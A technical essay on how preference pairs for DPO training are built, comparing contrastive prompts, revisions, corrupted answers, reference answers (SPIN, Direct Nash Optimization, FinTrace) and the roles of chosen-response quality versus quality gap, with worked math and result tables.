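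Using a judge reduces the problem because the chosen responses then come from many models. Tülu 3's judged data slightly lowered the rate at which Tülu-3-8B gave in. When Blank and colleagues replaced the responses to the same prompts with ones from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, the rate more than doubled. They recommend pairing models that are about equally sycophantic, or using a judge with a large pool of models. They tested only policies with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using one kind of test.

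Geng and colleagues found a less clear case in safety. Qwen2.5-3B is easier to trick into answering harmful requests than Qwen2.5-1.5B. Training a policy to prefer the 3B model's responses to the 1.5B model's lowered its score for resisting such tricks from 90.1 to 74.7. But training on Tülu 3's judged pairs also lowered the score, to 79.1, so most of the drop may have come from the prompts the two datasets shared.

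A developer can measure both models for known faults before pairing them, which takes few resources compared with training. Traits that nobody thought to measure are harder to deal with.

### Asking one model for a good answer and a bad one

If one model writes both responses, differences between models can't get into the pairs. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) prompted the same model twice, once with a short note calling for a harmless answer and once with a note calling for a harmful one. They labeled the response to the first prompt as chosen, without any further check. They then trained a reward model on the pairs and used it for reinforcement learning, since DPO had only just appeared.

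In one example, a user wants to make a damaging claim about someone. Two ordinary samples from LLaMA-7B both helped, one by suggesting a tweet and the other a vaguer claim. The judge still preferred the second with a probability of 0.577. With contrasting prompts, one response warned that the claim was probably false and could have serious consequences, and the other told the user to go ahead even though there was no justification.

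Yang and colleagues set two rules for the prompts. The positive prompt must be more likely to produce the desired quality, and the two prompts should otherwise look as similar as possible, ideally differing by only a word or two. The second rule keeps out unrelated differences, and they found it often deserved more attention than the first.

People rated the resulting policy against one trained on judged pairs of ordinary samples, with the two ratings in each comparison adding up to 9. When LLaMA-7B wrote and judged the training data, the policy trained with contrasting prompts won by 5.62 to 3.38 on harmlessness and 5.88 to 3.12 on helpfulness. When LLaMA-30B did so, the scores were 4.71 to 4.29 on harmlessness and 4.51 to 4.49 on helpfulness. Most of the advantage disappeared once the judge was good enough to label ordinary pairs.

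Both models are now far out of date, but that result is still relevant to later preference rounds. Labels by construction help most when the judge can't tell the responses apart, which can happen even with a strong judge once the responses have converged.

Models don't always follow the note. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that the response to the positive prompt can be the worse one, by chance or because the model understands instructions poorly. It therefore has the model score the responses afterwards, again with a pair of contrasting prompts. Newer models follow instructions much better, so they should make fewer of these mistakes, but they may exaggerate the flaws in the bad answer.

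### Revising the policy's own answer

Revising a response can produce a pair that differs very little. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) took a response from the policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging with as few changes as possible. Their method, CLAIR, uses the revision as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one.

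One prompt listed five restaurants and asked how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" was to the list. The policy's answer counted two restaurants in Paris in one line and three in the next. The revision kept the outline and corrected the two to three. It also added a remark about Paris's fame as a culinary capital, so even a light revision brought in some of GPT-4 Turbo's taste.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues made four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts and measured what percentage of all the tokens in each pair of responses appeared in both.

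| How the pair came about | Shared tokens |
|---|---|
| CLAIR revision over the policy's response | 43% |
| Two policy responses, judged | 39% |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own response over the policy's | 24% |
| Two responses from other models, judged | 18% |

The CLAIR pairs gave the best results of the four. Combined with a new loss that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues developed alongside CLAIR, they raised the policy's score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions, by 7.65%, which closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. The pairs in the third row of the table did worse, although their chosen responses came from the same strong model, working without the policy's draft. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that the narrow contrast mattered most, and report that training on high-quality responses can make a policy worse when the pairs differ in many uncontrolled ways.

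CLAIR always uses the policy's own response as the rejected one, as did the mixed pools that He and colleagues found to erase nearly all the benefit of training. CLAIR's revisions may avoid this problem because they keep so much of the policy's wording that there is little difference in style for the policy to learn instead of quality. However, the reviser must be able to find the policy's mistakes. Late in training, that may require a much stronger model than the policy, whereas making an answer worse takes much less ability than improving it.

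### Corrupting a good answer

A developer can also create a rejected response by inserting an error into a good one. Geng and colleagues call targeted corruption of existing data a promising source of pairs but leave it to future work. The DPO loss gives some idea of how such pairs would affect training.

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

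If the two responses are identical up to some token, the terms for the earlier tokens cancel in both the margin and the gradient. For example, if the rejected response copies a ten-step solution but flips a sign in the ninth step, the first eight steps contribute nothing, and the update reflects only the sign and what follows from it. A weaker model's solution would probably differ from the first sentence on, so the update would mix the error with every difference in wording.

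The label should also be reliable. GPT-5 nearly always scored the deliberately bad responses in Landesberg's data below the others. A subtle corruption would be harder to confirm, and some edits turn out to be harmless. For math and code, a program can check whether the corrupted version fails.

Inserted errors may not be errors the policy would make. A model asked to spoil an answer might contradict the previous line or misstate a well-known fact. A policy that has been through several rounds of training hardly ever does that, so the pair would teach it little, and pushing down such unlikely text also risks the squeezing effect. The developer can check for this using the policy's own probabilities. If the wrong token has a probability of 5% in its context, the policy sometimes makes that mistake and the pair is worth keeping. The developer can drop the pair if the probability is one in a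 million.

The same objection applies to weaker models, because length alone is often enough to identify their responses. In a fifth of Olmo 3's unjudged pairs, the chosen response was longer by about 564 tokens or more. The Olmo team therefore limited the difference to 100 tokens in chat data. That lowered the policy's math scores at first but led to a better model after reinforcement learning. A filter like this works only for differences that someone has noticed, and it did not prevent the rise in sycophancy.

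Pairs whose rejected response comes from a weaker model can still improve a policy that no longer makes that model's mistakes. The Olmo 3 policy already scored 58.8% on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, before it trained on pairs with rejected responses from Qwen3 0.6B, which scores 15.2%. After training, its AIME score rose to 66.3%, but its score for following exact instructions fell from 79.7% to 75.2%.

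All of these results come from a single stage of preference training. The closest evidence on repeated rounds comes from the self-rewarding runs that used the initial model's old responses as the rejected ones. Their lead over runs with ordinary pairs had stopped growing by the fourth round. A developer who runs more rounds could replace the weaker model with a better one as the policy improves, but the policy would have to stay far enough ahead of it for the labels to stay reliable. In Geng's experiments, a gap of about half a point on a five-point scale was enough.

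## Reference answers as the chosen response

A developer can use a reference answer from a human or a stronger model as the chosen response, instead of using a weaker model or deliberate errors to produce the rejected one. Many developers already have thousands of reference answers because they fine-tuned the policy on them before preference training.

The simplest way to use a reference answer is to label it as chosen and the policy's response as rejected on every prompt, without a judge. A more careful method adds the reference answer to the candidate pool, where it becomes the chosen response only if the judge prefers it. A developer can also show the reference answer to the judge as an aid and train only on the policy's own responses.

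### Always choosing the reference answer

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced the rule without a judge as SPIN, the method that barely improved as a baseline in the self-rewarding comparison. In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes a response $y'$ to every prompt. With $y^*$ for the reference answer, the loss is

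$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^* \mid x)}{\pi_t(y^* \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)$$

This is the DPO loss with the current policy as the reference model. The next round uses the same reference answers and fresh responses from the updated policy.

Chen and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained on UltraChat, a collection of chatbot dialogues, and took 50,000 prompts and reference answers from the same collection. One prompt asked how most commuters in Southampton travel. The model invented exact percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking, while the reference answer included a disclaimer about lacking current data and named buses as the traditional choice. After one round of training, the model's answer included a similar disclaimer and gave no percentages.

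SPIN raised the policy's average over six benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2 in four rounds. The first round added 2.7 points, the second 1.3, and the last two about one point between them. Further training to imitate the same kind of data added less than a point. By the second round, SPIN had also overtaken a version of the same model trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4. So a policy that had already trained on the reference answers could still improve by training on them again, as long as the training compared them with the policy's own mistakes.

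### Where SPIN stops learning

Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN stops changing the policy once the policy's responses have the same distribution as the reference answers. At that point, either response in a pair is equally likely to be the chosen one. Swapping the two turns the pair's margin $m$ into $-m$, and the average of $-\log\sigma(m)$ and $-\log\sigma(-m)$ is lowest at $m = 0$, where the policy is unchanged.

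The theorem identifies the stopping point but doesn't show that training reaches it. Write $p^*$ for the distribution of reference answers. If a round trains to the optimum, Chen and colleagues show that the new policy is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This is the formula for pairs labeled by source, with the policy as the rejected source. Taking logarithms shows that each round multiplies the gap between $\log \pi_t$ and $\log p^*$ by $1 - 1/\beta$, apart from a constant, so the gap shrinks only if $\beta$ is above one half. Suppose 30% of the policy's answers have some trait, compared with 40% of the reference answers. At $\beta = 1$, a fully trained round moves the policy to exactly 40%. At $\beta = 0.1$, it moves the policy to 97%, and the next round would overshoot even further in the opposite direction. Real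 rounds stop well before the optimum, which limits the overshoot, and Chen and colleagues recommend raising $\beta$ as the policy gets close to the reference answers.

SPIN can't train a policy to be better than its reference answers, as the SPIN paper acknowledges. The paper describes these answers as human data, but they came from UltraChat, whose dialogues were written by OpenAI's Turbo models, so the limit in this experiment was the quality of an older chatbot's answers. If a policy is already better than its reference answers, SPIN still trains it to be more like them. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) calls the assumption that the reference answer is always better very limiting.

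### Direct Nash Optimization

In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) let a judge decide whether the reference answer is better. Preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, in which case no single reward per response can describe them. Rosset and colleagues therefore define a response's reward as its probability of beating a fresh response from the current policy. The method is named after its goal, a Nash equilibrium from game theory, which here means a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any other. They prove that an idealized version of their algorithm reaches this on average over its rounds.

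The version they ran is a form of repeated DPO. They started from Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, and split about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts over three rounds. Each round works like this:

1. The policy writes five responses per prompt, which join a reference answer from GPT-4 Turbo.
2. GPT-4 Turbo scores all six side by side on a six-point scale.
3. Every response that scores 5 or 6 becomes the chosen one in a pair with each response at least 2 points lower. If the policy wrote the chosen response, a gap of 1 point is enough.
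4. The new pairs, plus a smaller sample of pairs from earlier rounds, go into one pass of DPO.

The minimum gap has a theoretical purpose besides removing near-ties. In the theory, the target win probability is $\sigma(\text{reward difference})$. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, so the target can't exceed $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73, but DPO treats every label as certain. Rosset and colleagues rescale the rewards and keep only pairs with wide gaps so that DPO better approximates the theoretical loss. In a separate test on fixed data, dropping the third of pairs with the narrowest gaps raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 9.6% to 11.6%.

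The reference answer can lose under this rule, and then the policy trains on its own response as the chosen one. Rosset and colleagues compared this rule with a restrictive version that drops every pair the reference answer doesn't win, and with SPIN's rule of always choosing the reference answer. In 2024, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4o in place of GPT-4 Turbo (*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, 2026). The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after three rounds, with raw rates in parentheses. The opponent was GPT-4 Turbo in the first study and GPT-4o in the second, so the columns are not comparable.

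| Rule | Orca-2.5, Rosset and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Tsai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.8% (7.0%) | 31.7% (35.5%) |
| No reference answer | | 37.0% (40.9%) |
| Reference always chosen | 16.2% (16.1%) | 35.2% (42.0%) |
| Reference must win | 21.6% (19.2%) | 38.0% (38.6%) |
| Either side may win | 22.6% (25.0%) | 43.9% (41.8%) |

After the length correction, both studies rank the rules in the same order, with always choosing the reference answer last. In Tsai's runs it scored slightly below using no reference answers, though that difference is within the noise. The raw rates are less consistent. Letting either side win gained almost nine points over always choosing the reference answer for Orca, but nothing for Llama. The Llama policy trained by letting either side win also wrote the longest answers in the comparison, averaging 5,324 characters, and Tsai and colleagues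 have not validated the length correction for answers that long. Each figure comes from a single training run. The evidence against always choosing the reference answer is fairly good, but the evidence for training on pairs where the reference answer loses is weaker.

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o each wrote the reference answers, labeled the pairs and judged the benchmark, so part of every gain may come from the trained model sounding like the judge. When Llama-3.1-70B labeled the pairs instead, Tsai and colleagues' main run kept 62% of its length-controlled gain, but GPT-4o still judged the benchmark. Labeling also adds a cost that SPIN avoids. Ko and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4's labels in Direct Nash Optimization at $34,000.

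### How soon the policy starts to win

Both studies counted how often the policy's response was the chosen one in pairs that set it against the reference answer.

| Round | Orca-2.5 | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 9% | 5% |
| 2 | 49% | 47% | 21% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% | 29% |

These are shares of the pairs that survived the filter, not of prompts. The rule requires a smaller gap when the policy wins, which inflates the shares, while any bias of the judge toward its own reference answers lowers them. Even so, a single round brought the policy's share close to half for two of the three models. Rosset and colleagues point out that in the restrictive version's last round, only 9,900 pairs had a clearly better reference answer, while SPIN's rule would have produced about 100,000 pairs. Many of the other 90,000 would have been near-ties, but some would have trained the policy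 to prefer the reference answer when its own was better.

### When the policy is better on 40% of prompts

Suppose that late in training, the policy's response is better than the reference answer on 400 of 1,000 prompts. Always choosing the reference answer mislabels those 400 pairs, which are the ones where the policy does best. With 40% of the labels wrong, the average push toward better answers is a fifth of what correct labels would give.

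Suppose a judge compares the two and is right 80% of the time, whichever is better. Among the 600 prompts where the reference answer is better, the judge picks it 480 times. Among the other 400, it wrongly picks the reference answer 80 times. A developer who keeps only the pairs where the judge picks the reference answer has 560 pairs, 80 of them mislabeled. A developer who keeps every pair has 1,000, with 200 mislabeled.

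| Rule | Pairs kept | Label error | Correct minus wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference always chosen | 1,000 | 40% | 200 |
| Reference must win | 560 | 14% | 400 |
| Either side may win | 1,000 | 20% | 600 |

Requiring the reference answer to win lowers the label error from 40% to 14% but discards 44% of the pairs. This rule has the cleanest labels of the three because it throws out the verdicts in favor of the policy, which are less reliable here (120 of those 440 are wrong). A developer with plenty of prompts can replace the lost pairs by sampling more, but when prompts are scarce, keeping both kinds of pair gives more usable signal.

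Whether a judge improves the labels depends on its accuracy $a$ and on the share $q$ of prompts where the policy's response is better than the reference answer. Per prompt, correct minus wrong labels come to $1 - 2q$ when the reference answer is always chosen, $a - q$ when a pair is kept only if the judge prefers the reference, and $2a - 1$ when either side may win. Both rules that use the judge do better than always choosing the reference when $a$ exceeds $1 - q$, the share of prompts where the reference is better. At $q = 0.4$, the judge needs more than 60% accuracy, and at $q = 0.1$, more than 90%. This may be why SPIN did well in its early rounds, when the policy was weak and always choosing the reference probably gave better labels than many judges could have.

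A judge that favors the reference answer does more damage than its average accuracy suggests. Suppose it is right 90% of the time when the reference answer is better but only 60% of the time when the policy's response is better. Its overall accuracy is 78%, nearly the same as before, but the filter now keeps 700 pairs, of which 160 (23%) are mislabeled. GPT-4 could easily have this bias when judging its own reference answers. A minimum score gap helps little, because it only requires the judge to favor its own answer more strongly.

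### What FinTrace's filter discards

*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the must-win rule to financial research with software tools. Each response is a trajectory, the full record of a model's reasoning, its calls to a financial data service, the results and its final answer. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the reference trajectory for each query. Cao and colleagues split the training queries into two sets. They trained the policy to imitate the reference trajectories in one set, then had it attempt the queries in the other. They kept a pair only if their scoring system rated the reference trajectory higher than the policy's.

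The filter discards ties and every query on which the policy scored higher than the reference. Some of those higher scores are judge errors, and discarding them does no harm. In the other cases the policy's trajectory was better, and a rule that allowed either trajectory to be chosen would have reinforced it. The reference trajectory is the chosen response in every remaining pair, so the policy can still fit every label by learning the frontier models' style.

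The scoring system may also make it hard for the policy to win. Its nine measures include how much a trajectory's tool calls overlap with the reference's, and whether it took more steps than the reference. A reference trajectory scores perfectly against itself on both. If these measures count toward the comparison, a policy that reaches the right answer with different tools is at a disadvantage. The references also aren't always right. Financial experts reviewed the 800 used for testing, but the training references came from the remaining queries. On the test queries, the same three frontier models averaged 2.4 to 3.0 out of 5 for factual correctness.

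DPO on the filtered pairs helped the larger of two Qwen3 policies but hurt the smaller one. At 32 billion parameters, the share of trajectories that ended without an answer fell from 43.9% to 5.8%, and answer quality rose from 1.93 to 2.71 on a five-point scale. At 8 billion, the unfinished share rose from 10.2% to 16.3% and quality fell from 2.52 to 2.35. The 32-billion-parameter policy often failed to finish, so a finished reference was an easy and usually correct choice. That advantage would shrink in a second round, when the filter would discard more of the policy's good trajectories. Cao and colleagues ran only one round and did not compare the filter with a rule that also keeps the policy's wins, so their results are stronger evidence for the training data as a whole than for the filter.

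### Training toward text the policy did not write

Even a correctly labeled reference answer is off-policy. The policy may be able to raise the answer's probability only slightly, and it can reduce the loss more easily by making its own response less likely. In the experiments on mixed pools, policies barely improved when the outside response was always chosen, and InCo-DPO's forced pairs had the same weakness.

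Training toward reference answers doesn't necessarily make the policy resemble them. Tsai and colleagues' Mistral policy began with responses of 806 characters, while GPT-4o's reference answers were 1,148. The reference answer was the chosen one in two thirds of the first round's pairs. The policy's responses grew to 2,049 characters by the second round and 2,951 by the third. This looks like the overshoot at small $\beta$, where the pairs push the policy toward longer responses without setting a target length. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama policy's responses were longer than the references from the start and still grew. GPT-4o's preferences among the policy's own responses probably contributed.

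Some abilities also declined. In Rosset and colleagues' tests, accuracy on grade-school math fell from 63.5% to 44.8% when the reference answer was always chosen, and to 54.2% when either response could be chosen. Chen and colleagues had seen a gain of more than 10 points on the same benchmark, so the decline isn't inevitable. A policy that already solves most of the problems may be hurt more by adopting another model's way of writing.

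Old reference answers are especially risky because DPO with fixed chosen responses behaves much like supervised fine-tuning. Tsai and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the top-rated UltraFeedback answers, most of which came from 2023 models. Its length-controlled win rate was 31.7% before fine-tuning, 33.7% after three passes, and 24.0% after ten.

Rosset and colleagues also conclude from theory that both responses should come from close to the current policy, because their bound on the training error grows when the pairs rarely include responses that the improved policy would write. Yet removing the reference answers lowered the length-controlled win rate of Tsai and colleagues' model by 7 points, though it lowered the raw rate by only 1. The theory addresses how accurately a round of training reaches its target, not whether the pool contains an answer good enough to learn from.

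Letting either the reference answer or the policy's response win eases this tension over successive rounds. In Tsai and colleagues' runs, the policy wrote the chosen response in 49% of Llama's new pairs in the first round and 72% in the third. For Mistral, the share rose from 33% to 77%. The training data therefore shifted from outside text toward the policy's own as the policy improved, much as Sun and colleagues recommend, without needing a separate test before each round.

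### Showing the reference answer to the judge

A developer can avoid the distribution shift by sampling both responses from the policy and showing the reference answer only to the judge. A judge that can't solve a tax problem can still identify which response matches the reference's figure.

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tests judges of this kind on tasks where no program can check the answer. It measures how often a judge picks the same response as human annotators on datasets such as LLMBar, in which one response follows the instruction and the other may only appear to. Judges did better with reference answers, whether they compared two responses or scored one at a time. But overall accuracy combines close pairs with easy ones, so the gain doesn't show how much a reference answer helps with the near-ties that fill later rounds.

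FinTrace offers a weak hint, from a different setting, that a reference helps an AI judge agree with humans. Cao and colleagues compared the judge's scores with human ones on three measures, using 30 trajectories for each. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge reached 0.86 for the logic of the steps and 0.72 for the quality of the answer, both with the reference trajectory in its instructions. It reached 0.63 for the relevance of the tool calls, without the reference. The measures differ in too many other ways to attribute the higher agreement to the reference, and the trajectories answered different queries, so the figures provide little evidence about close pairs.

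In the simple model of judge error, halving the judge's error has the same effect as doubling the spread in quality. If a reference answer halved the judge's error once the responses had converged, the share of mislabeled random pairs could fall from 40% to 31%. Whether it can do so depends on the task. It should help most where the judge lacks a fact or a worked solution, and least where both responses are correct and differ only in clarity.

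Showing the judge the reference answer could also mislead it on the 40% of prompts where the policy is already better. The judge may prefer a response that repeats a mistake or omission in the reference answer to one that corrects it. Its labels would then keep the policy from improving past the reference answers, as SPIN's labels do. Telling the judge that the reference answer may be wrong might reduce this. A developer can check by having trusted annotators label a few hundred close pairs, then running the judge on those pairs with and without the reference answer. The developer can count the results separately for prompts where the annotators prefer the policy's response to the reference.

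## Gap size against the quality of the chosen response

A developer can widen the quality gap by improving the chosen response with a reference answer or by making the rejected response worse with a weaker model. If only the gap mattered, the developer could use whichever was cheaper. Geng and colleagues come close to this view, since they improved a policy with chosen responses no better than its own. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite, that the quality of the chosen response matters most and the quality of the rejected response matters much less. Both groups trained the same starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT.

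### Changing one response at a time

Pan and colleagues used 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a public collection of assistant conversations. They gathered existing responses to each prompt, added some from Mistral models, and scored them all with a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. Each prompt ended up with five responses, which they ranked from best to worst. They built some training sets by keeping the best response as chosen and varying the rejected one, and others by keeping the worst response as rejected and varying the chosen one.

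The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The gap is the difference between the two responses' average reward-model scores on UltraFeedback.

| Chosen over rejected | Gap | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Best over high | 2.3 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Best over medium | 3.3 | 34.2% | 19.3% |
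| Best over low | 4.0 | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best over worst | 7.6 | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| High over worst | 5.3 | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium over worst | 4.4 | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low over worst | 3.6 | 25.8% | 15.2% |

Improving the chosen response from low to best gained 10.7 points on UltraFeedback and 5.7 on Open Assistant 2. Lowering the rejected response from high to worst gained only 2.9 and 1.3 points. Gap size can't explain this difference, because pairs with the best response chosen over a high one had less than half the gap of pairs with a high response chosen over the worst, yet produced the better policy on both sets of prompts.

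Pan and colleagues say that performance shows no steady trend as the rejected response gets worse. This holds for Open Assistant 2 and several other benchmarks, but on UltraFeedback the AlpacaEval win rate rose at every step, and most of the gain came from the last one. Rejecting the worst response did no harm here, which fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that the harm starts in much larger pools.

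Poor chosen responses can also weaken abilities the policy already had. On IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, the starting model scored 74.3%. Training on Open Assistant 2 lowered that to 72.3% with best-over-worst pairs and to 66.5% with low-over-worst pairs.

### Equal gaps and equal chosen responses

Varying only the chosen response also changes the gap, so Pan and colleagues built six more datasets from UltraFeedback to separate the two effects. Four combine good or poor chosen responses with a wide or narrow gap. The other two pair the good chosen responses with different rejected ones.

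| Dataset | Average chosen score | Gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: good chosen, wide gap | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| B: poor chosen, wide gap | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| C: good chosen, narrow gap | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| D: poor chosen, narrow gap | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |
| A with better rejected responses | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| C with worse rejected responses | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |

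Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap nearly equal raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 8.7 points (A over B) and 7.1 points (C over D). Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical raised it by 1.4 points with A's chosen responses and 0.8 points with C's. These last two gains are no larger than the standard error of a single win rate, so they may be noise.

The paper also compares A with C and B with D, and attributes gains of 4.6 and 3.0 points to the wider gap. It describes chosen quality as constant in these comparisons, but A's chosen responses score 0.58 higher than C's, and B's score 1.44 higher than D's. The comparisons with identical chosen responses are therefore more reliable.

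The datasets differ in score by unequal amounts, so the gains are easier to compare when each is divided by the change in score that produced it. Raising both responses by one point on the reward model's scale raised the win rate by 4.0 points at the wide gap and 2.3 at the narrow one. Lowering only the rejected response by one point raised the win rate by 0.9 points with A's chosen responses and 0.3 with C's. By this rough measure, raising quality improved the win rate several times as much as widening the gap. Better chosen responses also raised scores on the tests of knowledge, instruction following and grade-school math by 0.7 to 3.1 points, while changing the rejected response changed those scores by less than one point.

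Even training on dataset D, which had the worst chosen responses and a narrow gap, raised the win rate from 12.7% to 21.3%, more than 40% of the improvement from dataset A. Some of this gain may come from delta learning, but Pan and colleagues don't report how the reward model scored the policy's own answers, so we can't tell whether D's chosen responses were worse than what the policy already wrote.

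### Adding the policy's own responses

In another experiment, Pan and colleagues added on-policy responses to 10% or 20% of the pairs. For each of these pairs, the policy generated eight responses to the prompt, and the reward model picked the best. If that response scored higher than the original chosen response, it became the chosen response and the original became the rejected one. Otherwise, it replaced the rejected response.

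| On-policy share | Good chosen responses | Poor chosen responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| 10% | 39.4% | 27.7% |
| 20% | 39.2% | 27.4% |

The win rate rose by almost five points with good chosen responses but by less than two with poor ones. The gain with poor responses may be even smaller, because the table may use the wrong baseline. The 25.8% baseline matches the low-over-worst run on every benchmark, but the table lists it with the chosen score of the medium responses. If the right baseline is medium over worst, at 26.7%, the gains are only 1.0 and 0.7 points.

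Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data amplifies the quality of the rest of the dataset and can't make up for poor chosen responses. The result for poor data isn't surprising, since at least 80% of the pairs still had poor chosen responses. It is harder to explain why changing a tenth of the good pairs helped so much but changing a fifth didn't help more. Pan and colleagues didn't test larger shares, citing a risk of unstable training, though the best mixtures in *SIMPLEMIX* had half of their pairs on-policy.

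### When DPO becomes imitation

Pan and colleagues also prove that when the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones come from the current policy, as in SPIN, the average DPO update is close to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

The reason is that a policy's own samples have no average gradient. The probabilities of all responses add up to one whatever the parameters are, so

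$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = 0$$

When every pair has the same weight, the rejected responses therefore cancel out on average, and only the pull toward the chosen responses is left. Weights are equal at the start of training, when all margins are zero. For small margins, the theorem gives

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\left(-\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y^+ \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right)$$

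The first term in the brackets is the fine-tuning loss. The second is a small penalty for moving away from the reference model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

One experiment compared DPO, with the best responses as chosen and on-policy responses as rejected, against fine-tuning on the best responses alone. DPO reached a win rate of 37.6% on UltraFeedback and fine-tuning reached 35.8%. On Open Assistant 2, the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%. Across both sets of prompts and five benchmarks, DPO was ahead in nine of ten comparisons, usually by less than a point. The rejected responses seem to have helped slightly, but fine-tuning alone achieved 93% of DPO's gain on UltraFeedback.

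The approximation gets worse as training proceeds. Pan and colleagues justify it on the grounds that $\beta$ is usually small, between 0.03 and 0.1, but the margin also depends on the change in log-probability over a whole response, which can be large. If the difference in log-probability between the two responses changes by 20, the margin at $\beta = 0.1$ is 2 and the weight is 0.12, far from one half. Pairs then have unequal weights, and the rejected responses no longer cancel.

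They also stop canceling if the developer samples them once and the policy then moves away from them. This may be why SPIN improved a policy that gained little from further training to imitate the same kind of data.

### The policy that DPO aims for

For other kinds of pairs, Pan and colleagues derive the policy that unlimited data and training would produce. The result is the formula for pairs labeled by source, $\pi \propto (\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$, where $\pi_w$ is the distribution of chosen responses and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones. *RLVF* (2024) contains an earlier derivation for a method that trains on verbal feedback. The proof assumes that the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are independent draws from the two distributions. This fairly describes pairs where one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, but not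 judged pairs, because a response chosen against a poor alternative may be rejected against a better one.

A small example shows the size of the error. Suppose the policy writes two kinds of answer, A and B, equally often, and the judge prefers A in 80% of mixed pairs. Half of all pairs are mixed, so A makes up 65% of the chosen responses and 35% of the rejected ones. At $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies the odds of A over B by $(0.65/0.35)^2$, or 3.4. The exact factor is 4. It follows from a result in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) that uses the judge's preference within each pair and doesn't assume independence. If the judge always prefers A, the formula gives a factor of 9, but the exact one is infinite. In the datasets that Pan and colleagues trained on, the chosen response always scored higher than the rejected one, so they match this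 second case.

Where independence does hold, the formula supports delta learning. Suppose quality is a single number $y$, and that the chosen, rejected and reference responses are normally distributed with variance 1 and means $a$, $b$ and $m$. The log of the ratio between the chosen and rejected densities is

$$-\frac{(y-a)^2}{2} + \frac{(y-b)^2}{2} = (a-b)\,y + \text{constant}$$

which is a straight line in $y$. Dividing it by $\beta$ and adding the reference model's log-density, $-(y-m)^2/2$, gives another normal distribution with variance 1, whose mean is

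$$m + \frac{a-b}{\beta}$$

In this ideal case, the training responses affect the trained policy's mean only through the gap between them, $a - b$. With $m = 0$, $a = -1$, $b = -1.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, both kinds of training response are worse on average than the policy's own, but the trained policy has a mean of +1, which is better than either. With excellent responses that have the same gap, $a = 3$ and $b = 2.5$, the new mean is still +1, which is worse than either.

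The formula also shows which rejected responses a developer would need to use the policy's own responses as chosen. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) proves that if the chosen responses come from the reference model, only one distribution of rejected responses leads to a given target policy. In the example, if the chosen responses are at 0, reaching +1 requires rejected responses at −0.5.

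Pan and colleagues draw a different lesson from their theorem. They note that if $\beta = 1$ and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the trained policy matches the chosen responses, and they think it unreasonable to expect a policy much better than those. But this is a special case. With $b = m$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the mean moves twice the distance from the policy to the chosen responses.

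### Why chosen quality still matters

A beat B by 8.7 points, although datasets with equal gaps should perform the same in the ideal case. The difference probably arises largely because training data is limited in practice.

In the example with $a = -1$ and $b = -1.5$, the trained policy's responses center on +1. Out of 10,000 pairs, only about 228 chosen and 62 rejected responses would be at least that good, so the policy would have to learn how to respond at that level from about 290 of the 20,000 responses. If the pairs had the same gap but centered on +1, about half of the responses would be at least that good.

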